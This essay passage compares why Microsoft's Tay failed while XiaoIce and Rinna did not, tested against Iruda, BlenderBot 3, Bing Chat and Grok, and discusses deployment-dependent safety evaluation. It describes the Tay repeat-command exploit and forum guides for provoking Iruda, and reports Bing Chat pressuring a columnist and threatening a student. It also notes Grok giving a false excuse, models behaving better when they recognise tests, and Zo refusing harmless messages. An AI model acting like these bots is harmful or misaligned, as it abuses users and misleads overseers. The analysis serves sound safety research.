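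LINE tied most accounts to a phone number or a Facebook account, which made them less disposable than a typical Twitter account. This seems to have done little to prevent abuse in private chats, since users often sent Rinna death wishes and obscenities. LINE also gave users no public page on which to show one another what they had made Rinna say.

People could open a Twitter account under a false name with little more than an email address, and Twitter dealt with abuse mainly after users reported it. In an internal memo that leaked in February 2015, its chief executive, Dick Costolo, admitted that the company had been bad at dealing with abuse for years. Twitter tightened its rules on hateful conduct that December, three months before Microsoft released Tay. There is no sign that Twitter intervened against Tay's account before Microsoft withdrew the bot.

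Heavier moderation is therefore a plausible reason why public baiting of XiaoIce on Weibo did not escalate. It doesn't explain the difference between Tay and Rinna, which were on Twitter at the same time, and it explains little about private chats.

### Could Chinese censorship have prevented Tay's failure?

Several writers at the time thought Chinese censorship might have protected XiaoIce from trolls. Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *Tay and Xiaoice have much to tell us* quoted Peter Bright of Ars Technica, who suggested that censorship, and the restraint it teaches users, "may well protect the bot". For example, he said nobody could teach XiaoIce about the Tiananmen Square massacre, because such messages would disappear. Vanian wrote that local watchdogs would probably shut down any trolls, so XiaoIce learned mostly from inoffensive language.

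XiaoIce's developers admitted in 2014 that the online conversations they used were full of sexual language, and the bot then used an obscene pun about Tencent's founder on Weibo. This counts against Vanian's version. Vanian did add that the language was inoffensive "at least to China's authorities", which matters because the censors were mainly concerned with political trouble, as in Bright's example. Chinese rules also banned incitement to ethnic hatred, but a keyword list that existed mainly to protect the Communist Party might well not have included Hitler, let alone an American game developer.

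The Great Firewall blocks foreign websites for people inside China and has no effect on what one Weibo user types to another, so Tracy's *In Contrast to Tay, Microsoft's Chinese Chatbot, Xiaolce, Is Actually Pleasant* is wrong to credit it for the difference.

The Markkula Center's article suggested that people who are used to censoring themselves might find a chatbot's inauthentic voice less jarring, but it gave no evidence for this. Many of XiaoIce's users told it about heartbreak and loneliness late at night, which doesn't sound insincere.

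Censorship could have helped against an attack on Tay in other ways. Moderators might have closed the attackers' accounts or deleted their instructions, and some people would not have dared to join in under a registered name. But Tay was sending about 100 tweets a minute. If moderators had taken ten minutes to notice a problem, Tay would have sent another 1,000 tweets, and people would already have taken screenshots.

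The most convincing effect of Chinese censorship was on Microsoft itself. Li Di said that the XiaoIce team built its "enormous filter system" mainly because Chinese platforms had removed the bot. XiaoIce had already been removed once when Microsoft released Tay, so the company's developers in China had a reason for caution that its American team lacked. This explains the outcomes only partly, because much of the filtering probably came later and it failed to catch the "China dream" joke.

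Chinese-style controls might have made Tay's failure smaller, but they would also have prevented all users from discussing a long list of subjects. Removing the repeat command would have stopped many of the worst tweets without restricting those subjects.

### What the English-language press could see

Tay posted offensive messages in English, in public, a few hours after Microsoft had invited reporters to look. An offensive private reply in Chinese or Japanese could harm a bot's reputation abroad only if a user saved and published it and somebody then noticed and translated it, so most such replies would never have become known there.

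XiaoIce could have given many grossly offensive replies without anyone in the United States hearing about them. Microsoft claimed that XiaoIce had held 10 billion conversations by August 2015. If each conversation was a single message and reply, and only one reply in a million was grossly offensive, XiaoIce would have given 10,000 such replies.

The sessions that users published are some evidence on the other side. Users had published 6 million by then, according to Zhou and colleagues, which would be roughly 1% of all their sessions with XiaoIce. If XiaoIce had regularly talked like Tay, some of those posts would surely have shown it. The sample is far from random, though, because users chose what to share and Weibo could delete it.

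English-language writers also tended to find what they expected. Eponymous Pickle's *Cultural Differences in Chatbots* (2016) reposted part of an article in The Register that contrasted "sweet XiaoIce" with "foul-mouthed Tay". The article treated the contrast as cultural, but it compared a bot on WeChat with a bot on Twitter, so the difference between private and public chat would have explained the contrast just as well. Tracy's cheerful account of XiaoIce relied partly on Microsoft's own apology for Tay. Tracy gave the bot's Weibo following as 850,000, when Vanian had reported 40 million.

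Rinna's praise for Hitler reached English readers because Kotaku investigated after Tay failed, though the headline was about anime. But English-language reporters quickly covered XiaoIce when its jokes offended patriots in 2017. They were more alert to censorship in China and eccentricity in Japan than to racism in either country.

Nobody seems to have measured this bias, so its size is a matter of judgement. It probably makes XiaoIce and Rinna look less offensive than they were. It can't explain the whole gap, because Tay did post many offensive tweets and Microsoft did withdraw it.

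### Ranking the explanations

The evidence is strongest for the repeat-after-me function as a cause of Tay's scandal, because people traced particular tweets to it. The organised attack comes second, because its timing is well documented and it explains how a fault that one person could have exploited produced so much material in a few hours. Public exposure ranks third because, although it gave the attackers an audience and the press its screenshots, XiaoIce and Rinna also posted in public and survived.

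Better filters and longer experience probably helped XiaoIce, and they would rank higher as explanations if Microsoft had published the date it introduced each safeguard. Platform moderation and state censorship are weaker explanations because neither accounts for why Tay and Rinna fared differently, and XiaoIce was publicly rude even under both. National differences in politeness are the weakest explanation because the messages people sent Rinna directly contradict it.

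The ranking of explanations changes for other outcomes. Culture is a plausible explanation for XiaoIce's popularity, along with its early start and its presence on services that hundreds of millions of people already used. Censorship is the best explanation for XiaoIce's political evasions, although Microsoft never confirmed why it filtered the topics it did. Zo probably refused harmless messages more because Microsoft feared another Tay than because of anything about American users.

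Four cases can't settle how much each factor contributed. Suppose the severity of a scandal, y, were simply a weighted sum of the seven differences in the upper part of the table:

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₇x₇

Each x describes a bot on one row, and each w is the weight of that row. The four bots give four equations for seven unknown weights, so if any set of weights fits the outcomes, infinitely many others fit equally well. The real relationship is also more complicated than a sum, because the repeat command and the attack made each other worse.

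The earlier launches also influenced later ones, so the four weren't independent trials. eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* recounted that XiaoIce's popularity encouraged Microsoft to build Tay. Tay's failure then gave the company good reason to make Zo both more private and more cautious at the same time, so Zo's record can't show which change mattered.

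## Later chatbots as tests: Iruda, BlenderBot 3, Bing Chat and Grok

Explanations fitted to four Microsoft chatbots need testing on others. Iruda in South Korea, Meta's BlenderBot 3 in the United States, Microsoft's Bing Chat, and Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, are useful tests because these later chatbots combined the suspected causes differently. All four are known partly for their failures, so they can show that a supposed protection such as private chat isn't enough, but they can't show how often it works.

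### Iruda: hate speech without a public account

The Seoul startup Scatter Lab released Iruda, also called Lee Luda, on Facebook Messenger on 23 December 2020, with the persona of a 20-year-old female student. Within three weeks it had more than 750,000 users, over 80% of them teenagers, according to The Korea Times (2021). If East Asian manners or private chat had kept Rinna out of trouble, they should have protected Iruda too.

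A week after the launch, someone posted on the Korean forum Arca.live about sexualising Iruda. Oh's *Navigating Gendered Anthropomorphism in AI Ethics* describes guides on male-dominated forums for getting the bot to respond to sexual commands, with screenshots as proof. So Korean users were sharing methods much as 4chan's users had with Tay, although each had to try them in a private chat.

Iruda also insulted minorities. Buaeri's *AI 'Iruda' Service Temporarily Suspended* reports that it called lesbians "disgusting", said Black people looked "creepy" and objected to subway seats for pregnant women.

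The Korea Herald's *CEO says controversial AI chatbot 'Luda' will socialize in time* (2021) reported that Scatter Lab's chief executive, Kim Jong-yoon, denied that Iruda was a repeat of Tay, on the grounds that it did not immediately learn from its conversations. Kim was probably right, but that makes the company look worse, because the insults then came from its own data. Iruda was a retrieval-based chatbot. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea*, it chose its replies from 100 million messages that women in their twenties had sent on KakaoTalk, the country's main messaging app. Scatter Lab had collected them through two other apps, including Science of Love, which analysed couples' chats to estimate their affection for each other. Some of Iruda's hateful replies may therefore have been copied from private conversations.

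Scatter Lab did not clean its store of replies well enough. Kim told Sarah Chea (채, 2021), in *Lee Lu-da 2.0*, that the company had tested the bot on about 2,000 people for six months and banned the offensive words it found in their conversations. Then 820,000 people used it. Suppose that one user in 10,000 would think of a particular way to provoke the bot. The chance that a test with 2,000 people includes anyone who thinks of it is

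1 − (1 − 1/10,000)²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 18%

Among 820,000 users, about 82 people would think of it, and any of them could post it on a forum.

Reusing private messages caused a second scandal. Oh writes that Iruda disclosed real names, addresses and bank accounts. Scatter Lab said it had removed names, numbers and English text, and Kim later claimed that 19 of about 20 controversial screenshots were "either manipulated or mosaics". But South Korea's privacy regulator found that the company had made no effort to remove names, phone numbers or addresses from the 9.4 billion messages it used to train its algorithms. The company and the regulator could both be right if Scatter Lab cleaned only the store of replies. The company had also put 1,431 messages on the code-sharing site GitHub, revealing 22 names and 34 locations.

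Scatter Lab suspended Iruda after about 20 days. In April 2021 the regulator imposed penalties of 103.3 million won (about $92,900) for eight violations of privacy law. The penalties concerned personal data rather than hate speech. In June 2025 a Seoul court awarded the plaintiffs up to 400,000 won each in damages. Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab* lists the ruling as under appeal.

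Scatter Lab relaunched Iruda on its own platform on 27 October 2022. The new version generated its replies, and the company added a program to detect abusive users and a system of penalties for them. Lee reports in *Controversial AI 'Iruda' on Discriminatory Remarks... Returns After Receiving Better Training* that the company counted 99.56% of replies in a random sample as safe. That is a good rate, but a user who received 300 replies in a day would still get one or two unsafe ones on average.

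Iruda is strong evidence against the idea that East Asian users are too polite to cause trouble, although what happened in South Korea may not apply to China and Japan. Its popularity fits the finding that people in the region are more open to chatbots as companions. Keeping chats private didn't prevent a scandal but may have delayed it, since Iruda lasted weeks and Tay lasted hours.

### BlenderBot 3: counting offensive replies

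Meta's researchers published what Microsoft never did: an estimate of how often their chatbot said something offensive, and to whom.

On 5 August 2022 Meta opened BlenderBot 3 to adults in the United States on a public web page. The bot was a large language model that composed its own replies and could search the internet. Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *BlenderBot 3*, explain that a trained classifier and a keyword list checked each user's message, and then the bot's reply before the user saw it. If either found a problem, the bot changed the subject. Users could mark each reply as good or bad and give a reason. The developers planned to retrain the bot later in large batches, so it did not learn from this feedback immediately.

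Within days, people were sharing embarrassing screenshots of BlenderBot 3. Fortune (2022) described one in which the bot called Jews "overrepresented among America's super rich". Joelle Pineau, who ran fundamental AI research at Meta, wrote in Meta AI's *BlenderBot 3* (2022) that such replies were painful to see but that building robust systems required public trials. Meta kept the bot online. Pineau reported that users had flagged only 0.11% of 260,000 replies as inappropriate, or about 290.

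That figure was far too low. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) reports that paid raters found 1.1% of the bot's replies inappropriate in a sample from the first three and a half months, while users had flagged 0.1%.

Xu and colleagues also separated "standard" conversations from "adversarial" ones, in which Meta's safety classifier flagged more than 5% of the messages. They acknowledged that this cut-off was fairly arbitrary.

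| | Standard | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the bot's replies | 71% | 29% |
| Users' messages that raters found inappropriate | 4.8% | 23.0% |
| Bot's replies that raters found inappropriate | 0.59% | 2.4% |
| Bot's replies that users flagged as inappropriate | 0.099% | 0.104% |

The bot was about four times as likely to give an inappropriate reply in an adversarial conversation as in a standard one, so hostile users matter, as they seem to have done for Tay. But if the raters' sample was representative, nearly 40% of the inappropriate replies came in standard conversations, and removing every troll would not have prevented those.

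The last row shows why Meta's early figure looked so good. Users flagged replies at almost the same rate in both groups, although raters found far more bad replies in the adversarial group. People who were trying to get an offensive reply had little reason to complain when they succeeded. Microsoft relied partly on user complaints to correct Zo, so it may have missed many replies trolls provoked.

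These rates also support exposure as an explanation for Tay's scandal. At these rates, BlenderBot gave about 31,000 inappropriate replies in three and a half months, yet the trial continued. The public saw only the replies that people shared. If Tay had been no worse than BlenderBot was in adversarial conversations, about 2,300 of its 96,000 tweets would still have been inappropriate, all posted publicly in a single day. The comparison is rough, because Meta's raters may have counted remarks much milder than Tay's as inappropriate.

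Xu and colleagues also thought that publicity had brought in hostile users. In a small trial before the launch, when the only users were people who had seen an advert, they found far fewer adversarial conversations and less talk about divisive politics or Meta itself. That would help explain why Tay, which Microsoft launched with a burst of press coverage, had a worse start than the quietly released Zo. But they gave no figures, and the earlier paper, by Shuster and colleagues, suggests the opposite. It reported that raters judged 31% of users' messages in that trial to be bad, and 42% of the bad ones to be rude or inappropriate. That is 13% of all messages, compared with 10.3% after the launch. The samples may not be comparable, so the effect of publicity is plausible but unproven.

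### Learning from some users and not others

Meta wanted BlenderBot to learn from its users, a practice many people believed had ruined Tay. Xu and colleagues first simply added everything users had written to the training material of a smaller version of the model. An automatic score for the quality of its replies fell from about 83% to 79%. When they instead trained it to repeat replies that a separate program had judged good and to avoid those judged bad, the score rose to 90%.

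Trolls can sabotage this kind of selection by marking offensive replies as good. In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju and colleagues (2022) simulated this by making half of the contributors trolls who mislabelled messages as safe or unsafe. A classifier trained on all the contributors' labels was wrong 31% of the time, compared with 4% when everybody was helpful.

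Their remedy was to judge contributors as well as individual labels. A program uses the rest of the data to predict each label, then checks how often each contributor disagrees with the predictions. Someone who is repeatedly wrong is probably a troll, so the program discards that person's contributions. Combining this with a check on individual labels reduced the error rate to 12%. Even a perfect troll detector would have left it at 8%, because removing the trolls also removes data.

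A filter of this kind protects only future versions of a bot, so it would not have stopped Tay's dictated tweets.

Another Meta experiment reproduced Zo's main fault. Xu and colleagues trained the small model to answer unsafe messages with one stock sentence about changing the subject. Its replies became almost perfectly safe, but its quality score fell from 90.4% to 39.7% because it also used the sentence in harmless conversations. When they varied the wording and added examples of harmless conversations in which the model should not refuse, the quality score returned to 90.4%, and more than 99% of replies were still safe, even in the most hostile conversations. Both scores came from Meta's own classifiers, not from people, but the result suggests that developers can teach a bot when not to refuse, which they can't do with a blocklist like Zo's.

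### Bing Chat: five questions at a time

Microsoft opened Bing Chat, a web search assistant, to invited testers on 7 February 2023. It was built on an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4, and its internal name was Sydney. Conversations were private. Microsoft had not designed it as a companion, but some testers treated it as one.

Kevin Roose, a columnist at The New York Times, talked to Bing Chat for about two hours. He asked about its hidden desires, and it eventually told him that it loved him and that he was unhappy in his marriage. When he tried to change the subject, it kept returning to its love for him. Other testers posted screenshots in which Bing insisted that the year was still 2022 or threatened a student who had published its secret instructions.

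Roose acknowledged that he had deliberately pushed the bot away from ordinary searches, but he was not taking part in a coordinated attack or dictating its replies. His newspaper published the whole transcript, so a private exchange became one of the most widely read chatbot conversations in the world. As with Iruda, private chat hid most bad replies but did not limit the audience for the worst ones.

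Microsoft blamed long sessions, saying that after 15 or more questions Bing could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into replies that were unhelpful or in the wrong tone. Such a model generates each reply from the conversation so far, so a strange turn early on can influence everything after it. On 17 February Microsoft limited users to five turns per session and 50 per day. Starting a new session removed the earlier conversation from the model's input. Microsoft raised the session limit to six turns four days later and kept relaxing it over the following months.

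Microsoft could limit Bing chats to five turns because Bing was a search tool, and the company said most people found what they wanted within five turns. XiaoIce's average session lasted 23 turns, so the same limit would have ruined it as a companion.

Bing Chat also points to how a bot produces its replies as a cause, which is easy to miss when comparing only XiaoIce, Rinna, Tay and Zo. XiaoIce retrieved most of its replies from a store, which probably made it harder for a long conversation to push it into a consistently disturbing character. Bing composed every reply afresh, and its model was much better than those of the earlier bots, so it could pursue Roose with arguments that Tay could not have put together.

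### Grok: another sixteen hours

Grok resembles Tay more than the other three do, because it answers people publicly on X, formerly Twitter. On 8 July 2025 it praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and suggested that people with Jewish surnames were more likely to spread hate online.

xAI's apology, quoted in iHeart's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), blamed an update to code outside the language model. According to the company, old code had made Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts", including extremist ones. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* adds that the update took effect at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July and brought back a set of discarded instructions. It remained active for 16 hours, almost exactly as long as Tay's first run.

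The old instructions told Grok to reply like a human, keep its answers engaging, match the tone of the post and not worry about offending people who were politically correct. xAI said they had led Grok to prioritise earlier posts in a thread, including hateful ones, over answering responsibly. The company did not say why the update contained the old instructions.

| | Tay, March 2016 | Grok, July 2025 |
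|---|---|---|
| Experience in use | None | Available since 2023 |
| Time before the company stopped it | About 16 hours from launch | 16 hours from the update |
| How users' words got in | Many users dictated tweets | Grok matched the tone of posts in the thread, according to xAI |
| Company's explanation | Coordinated attack on a vulnerability | Faulty update |
| Repair | Withdrawal, then a different bot on private services | Removal of the old code, a rewritten system and published instructions |
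| Public return | Only by accident | Within days |

Trolls encouraged Grok, but users could get offensive answers without a repeat command or a campaign on 4chan. In one exchange reported by Maginative, a user asked Grok to identify a woman in a screenshot. Grok gave a name and accused her of celebrating the deaths of white children in the Texas floods. This is more like Tay's reply about Ricky Gervais than the tweets users dictated to it, because Grok produced the hateful content itself in response to a question.

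If xAI's account is right, a public platform can cause trouble in two ways. It gives a bad reply a large audience, and it adds strangers' posts to the bot's input. Someone on X could ask Grok an innocent question in a thread where other people had already posted hateful messages, and Grok could imitate them, whereas a private chat would contain no other users' posts to imitate.

xAI's explanation may be incomplete. The company said the fault was independent of the language model. Yet on 12 July, the day of the apology, Musk wrote that he had spent hours trying to solve the problem with instructions but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level." Both the instructions and the model could have contributed. An instruction to match people's tone includes nothing about Hitler, so the model's training must also have allowed it to praise him. The Decoder called xAI's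 explanation "a flimsy excuse" and noted that outsiders still knew little about Grok's training data.

Grok's own explanation for its posts was unreliable. PolitiFact reports that at around 6 p.m. Eastern time, as the 16 hours were ending, Grok attributed them to "an earlier model iteration". xAI's later statement contradicts this, and a chatbot can produce a plausible excuse without any information about what went wrong.

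xAI published Grok's new instructions, which was an improvement on Microsoft's silence. One instruction allowed Grok to ignore users who tried to force a partisan answer or a particular format on a political question. This is a sensible defence against a milder version of Tay's weakness, in which users dictate the form of an answer rather than its exact words.

xAI had less excuse than Microsoft for reacting slowly. In May 2025 Grok had inserted remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa into unrelated replies, and xAI had promised to monitor it around the clock. Grok's experience in public did not protect it in July either, because one update changed how it behaved overnight. XiaoIce's 22 months of practice before Tay's launch may therefore have mattered less than the care its developers took with each new version.

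Musk said on 9 July that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". By then xAI had stopped Grok's public text replies, but people could still talk to it privately, according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content*. Stopping only the public replies makes sense if the fault affected only the public account, as xAI claimed. But xAI, like Microsoft with Tay, published no figures comparing public replies with private ones.

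Grok's public replies caused another scandal around the start of 2026. Users tagged it under photos of women, and in some cases of minors, and got it to post sexualised versions. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. In January, X first restricted image generation in replies to paying subscribers, then said it had blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothes. Tay had also captioned pictures supplied by users, but the main harm in that case was to Microsoft's reputation, whereas Grok's images harmed identifiable women, many of whom had never interacted with it.

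## Can a chatbot be judged safe apart from where it is used

By March 2016, XiaoIce had been available in China for 22 months, and Microsoft took its popularity there as a reason to try a similar bot with Americans. That reasoning applies to safety only if whatever prevented serious problems with XiaoIce in China would also be present in the United States.

### The argument

The case against carrying a safety record from one place to another runs as follows:

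1. The harm a chatbot does depends on what users send, how the bot replies to a given message, who sees the replies, and how fast the operators notice trouble and act.
2. Only the replies to given messages come with the software. The users, the audience and the operators can all change with the deployment.
3. A good record is the joint result of all these things.
4. A good record in one place therefore doesn't establish that the bot will be safe in another.

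A chatbot's good record in one place is still evidence that it will be safe in another, and fairly strong evidence if the two places are very similar. A bot that has behaved well on LINE will probably behave well on a similar messaging app in Japan.

The second step may even overstate how consistent the software is. A bot that reuses what people tell it can reply differently after a month of talking with trolls, and xAI said that Grok imitated the hateful posts around it.

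Microsoft's move from XiaoIce to Tay was riskier than most because the software changed along with the culture. Tay had its own persona, training material and repeat-after-me function. In his apology, Peter Lee mentioned the difference in culture only when asking whether Tay would appeal to users. But Microsoft did not rely on XiaoIce's record alone, since it also built filters for Tay and tested it.

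Shortly after Tay's failure, Santa Clara University wrote that in a closely monitored society "a chatbot learns different lessons". That may be true, but Chinese users had baited XiaoIce too, which was also a warning.

### The same bot in two places

A simple model shows how much the setting can matter. All its numbers are invented for illustration.

Offensive views = N × [a × p + (1 − a) × q] × v

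N is the number of replies, and a is the share of messages that are hostile. The chance of an offensive reply is p for a hostile message and q for an ordinary one, and v is the number of people who see each reply.

| | Private chat | Public account |
|---|---|---|
| Replies (N) | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Hostile share of messages (a) | 1% | 20% |
| Chance of an offensive reply to a hostile message (p) | 5% | 5% |
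| Chance of an offensive reply to an ordinary message (q) | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Offensive replies | about 60 | about 1,008 |
| Viewers per reply (v) | 1 | 500 |
| Offensive views | about 60 | about 504,000 |

The bot is the same in both columns, but the public account produces about 8,400 times as many views of offensive output. The larger audience multiplies the total by 500, and the additional hostile users multiply it by almost 17.

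Suppose the company knows only that 0.06% of the bot's private replies were offensive. Even if it correctly expects 500 viewers per reply, it will predict about 30,000 offensive views in public, far below 504,000. The private rate is low mainly because few private users were hostile. A company that measured p and q separately, roughly as Meta did for BlenderBot 3, could make a better prediction by using a new value for a.

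Improving the bot helps, but not enough to offset the change of setting. If the developers cut p to 0.5%, the public account still produces 54,000 offensive views. Operators can prevent more offensive views by stopping the bot quickly than developers can by improving it this much. At Tay's pace of about 100 tweets a minute, the bot would take nearly 17 hours to send 100,000 replies. If staff stop the unimproved bot after one hour, it will have sent 6,000 replies and produced about 30,000 offensive views.

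The model treats p as fixed, which makes the bot look safer than it is. p is an average over whatever hostile users type. If they discover a command that always works and use it in half of their messages, p rises from 5% to 52.5% without any change to the software, and the public total passes 5 million.

Counting views is also a poor way to measure some harms. By that measure, a private chat looks 500 times safer here because only one person reads each reply. But when Ming Xuan wrote to XiaoIce from a rooftop, a bad reply could have harmed him even if nobody else read it, and nobody else was there to correct it. A platform that limits the damage from racist jokes may still be a dangerous place for a bot to talk to someone in despair.

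### Faults that travel

Tay's repeat command is the best argument that a chatbot can be judged apart from where it is used. The command would have worked in Beijing or Tokyo just as it did in the United States, and a tester could have found it without any users. Removing it would have fixed the problem everywhere. Iruda's privacy problem was similar, because Scatter Lab had collected the private messages before any user opened the app.

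Testers can also ignore the question of who the users will be and assume the worst. Suppose every message to the public account is hostile, so that a = 1. To keep the total down to 60 views, the developers need

p ≤ 60 / (100,000 × 500) = 0.0000012

or about one offensive reply in 830,000. A bot that met this standard would produce few offensive views even on a very hostile platform of that size.

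Showing that a bot rarely gives offensive replies takes a lot of testing. If testers send n independent messages and get no offensive reply, they can be 95% confident that the true rate of offensive replies is below about 3/n. To show that the rate is below about 1.2 per million, they would need to send 2.5 million hostile messages without a single failure. A program can send that many, but the calculation assumes that the test messages resemble the ones real attackers will send. Tay's attackers copied what they saw working, so their messages were neither independent nor typical of what a tester would have tried.

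Testers learn much more about how a chatbot will behave elsewhere from a laboratory attack that succeeds than from one that fails. If the bot repeats slurs on command, anyone using that version can make it do so. But testers who can't get it to say something vile have learned only how it responds to the provocations they thought of.

The same fault can do more harm on one platform than on another. Someone who told Tay to repeat a slur on Kik would have read their own words back. On Twitter, the same command posted the slur from a public account with tens of thousands of followers.

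### Judging a system in its setting

Engineers in other fields assume that safety depends on setting. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) gives the example of self-driving cars, which engineers assess for particular road layouts, speed limits and weather, and calls this "downstream" safety. Work on the most advanced AI models usually concerns "upstream" safety, such as whether a model can produce instructions for a bomb, regardless of the product it is used in.

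*Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) makes a related argument about software designed to be fair. One example is a program that estimates whether a defendant will fail to appear in court. Its designers might guarantee that racial disparities in its scores stay below some limit. But a judge decides whom to release, and may follow some scores and ignore others, so the guarantee no longer holds for the people who go to jail. Selbst and colleagues call this mistake the "framing trap", because the designers checked only the program, while fairness also depends on the judge and the court.

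Microsoft's mistake resembles what Selbst and colleagues call the "portability trap." Programmers learn to value code they can reuse anywhere, so they are tempted to move a tool into a social setting that its assumptions don't fit. Selbst and colleagues warn that a system may not transfer well even between two courts doing the same job.

They would probably object to the worked example, too. They criticise technical methods that treat a new setting as merely a shift in the statistics of the data, and the formula does much the same by changing a and v. The formula works only if people everywhere agree on which replies are offensive. XiaoIce's joke about the "China dream" would have passed an American test for offensiveness, but it probably got the bot removed from QQ. For replies like this, p and q from one country measure the wrong thing in another. The objection is much weaker for leaking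 a bank account number, which is a failure almost anywhere.

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) turned the general idea into a three-layer plan for testing. Capability tests examine the system and its parts, so for Tay they would have included typing slurs after the repeat command. Human interaction tests examine what people do with the system and how it affects them. For Tay, that would have meant watching whether strangers tried to break it. The third layer covers effects on society, such as whether a bot's posts add to an existing harassment campaign.

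Weidinger and colleagues call capability tests "critical, but insufficient". In a survey of tests published up to October 2023, they found that few examined human interaction or wider effects. Many tests for discrimination covered only gender or skin colour, so a bot that changed the subject whenever someone mentioned being Muslim could have passed them.

Weidinger and colleagues' plan can't identify every harm before release. Loneliness from heavy use may take a long time to appear, and some effects on society arise only once millions of people use a product. In the meantime, they suggest looking at comparable technologies, which for Tay would have included Coca-Cola's bot.

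### Is safety ever a property of a model?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI safety is not a model property* (AI as Normal Technology, 2024) that, with a few exceptions, nobody can answer a safety question about a model without specifying where people will use it.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is an email that tricks someone into clicking a link. The text may be an ordinary reminder about a deadline. The danger comes from the linked web page, which is not in the model's input. The model could be sure of refusing such requests only by refusing to write emails at all. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most defences against misuse to be outside the model, for example in email scanners. They also think malicious users are easier to catch by reviewing an account's hundreds of requests together than by judging each request alone.

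They warn that safeguards inside a model will miss some misuse and also refuse innocent requests. Zo's filter did both, although it was much cruder than the safeguards they had in mind.

However, their argument explains less of Tay's failure than the title suggests. They were writing mainly about misuse, and said the argument applied less strongly to bias and toxic language. A call for genocide is objectionable whoever asked for it, so a filter can recognise it without knowing the user's plans. Whether Tay's reply "It was made up" was harmless or appalling depended on the question, which Tay had but could not use properly.

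The argument fits Grok's edited photos better, since Grok had no information about whether the woman in a picture had consented. Narayanan and Kapoor first listed sexual images made without consent as an exception to their rule, then changed their minds for this reason. They still thought it sensible for developers to make models refuse all requests for nude images, because this restricts innocent users much less than refusing to write emails would.

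Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the surrounding system, and that blanket statements do not help anyone choose between them. This is good practical advice, but Narayanan and Kapoor could accept it and still deny that a model can be judged safe apart from where it is used. They had already said that testing and improving models was not useless.

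### Testing across languages and cultures

Developers can test some differences between places before release. Weidinger and colleagues treat a model's performance in different languages as a capability, which testers can measure without real users. The studies of political censorship found that both Chinese and American models could answer differently in Chinese and English, so testing a model in English doesn't show what it will say in Chinese, even if the users and the platform stay the same.

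Translating the test only partly solves the problem, because a test translated from English would never include a local pun such as XiaoIce's "Grass Mud Horse". Local testers need to write new provocations and judge the replies. They would also know which subjects to include, such as the "China dream" in China or, in South Korea, the subway seats for pregnant women that Iruda objected to.

Translated questions still let a developer compare a chatbot's answers across languages on the same subject. But a good average score on those questions may mean that the test leaves out the hard local ones.

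### Passing the test and failing in use

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap" between how models perform in tests and in real use. In one study it cites that is particularly relevant to companion chatbots, models trained to sound warm or empathetic became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Their scores on standard tests stayed about the same.

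The report concluded from this that some harms appear only after release. A narrower conclusion seems safer, because researchers measured these errors in an experiment. Standard tests missed them, but a developer could run better tests before release. Any company that gives a tested model a sympathetic persona should test it again afterwards.

Another approach is to make the test more like real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes a method that uses conversations people had with an earlier model, stripped of identifying details. The researchers keep the beginning of each conversation and have the new model write the next reply. The share of bad replies gave an informative estimate of the share after release, and a better one than conversations chosen for being adversarial gave. The new model was also less likely to show signs of recognising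 a test than in traditional evaluations. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use.

This method suits a company that is updating an existing service. It would have been much less useful for moving from XiaoIce to Tay, because XiaoIce's old conversations contained provocations from Chinese users, not the instructions that 4chan users gave Tay. Public collections of chats also produced informative results, which could help a company that has no conversations of its own. But since the new model writes only one reply, the test can't fully show how a long conversation, like Kevin Roose's two hours with Bing Chat, would develop.

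Researchers who study companion apps often use programs to play the users. In *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026), artificial users represented different groups at risk, and a second program checked that each message suited the character before sending it to the app. The apps' supportive replies, which often mirrored the user's feelings, sometimes reinforced harmful behaviour. *CompanionSafe* (2026) used invented companions and conversations as well as invented users. These methods avoid exposing vulnerable people to a dangerous experiment, but researchers can't tell from an invented conversation how often real users have one like it.

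*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) compared products under identical conditions, with users at different stages of a crisis. Companion apps and Grok 4.3 were the most harmful. Gemini 3.1 Pro was in the middle, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 had substantially lower rates of harm. Another language model judged the products, using criteria that experts had reviewed.

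Since the conditions were the same, those differences can't be due to one product having nicer users. This is good evidence that part of a chatbot's safety doesn't depend on where it is used. But the researchers stressed that the design of the finished product shapes its behaviour, so testing the underlying model can't replace testing the app.

| Test | What a good result can certify | What it leaves open |
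|---|---|---|
| Inspecting code and commands | This version lacks a particular fault, such as a repeat command | Faults nobody looked for |
| Deliberate attacks by testers | The attacks they tried failed | New attacks, and how common attacks will be |
| A fixed set of questions | One version does better than another on those questions | How often bad replies occur in real use |
| Replaying old conversations | The likely rate of bad replies with similar users | New kinds of user, and long conversations |
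| A small release by invitation | The rate among those users | What strangers and organised trolls will do |
| Monitoring after launch | The rate so far in this deployment | Other places, and the next update |

### What California requires of operators

*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, published in October 2026, wrongly stated that no mandatory safety standards existed specifically for companion chatbots. California's standards had been in force for nine months and China's since July.

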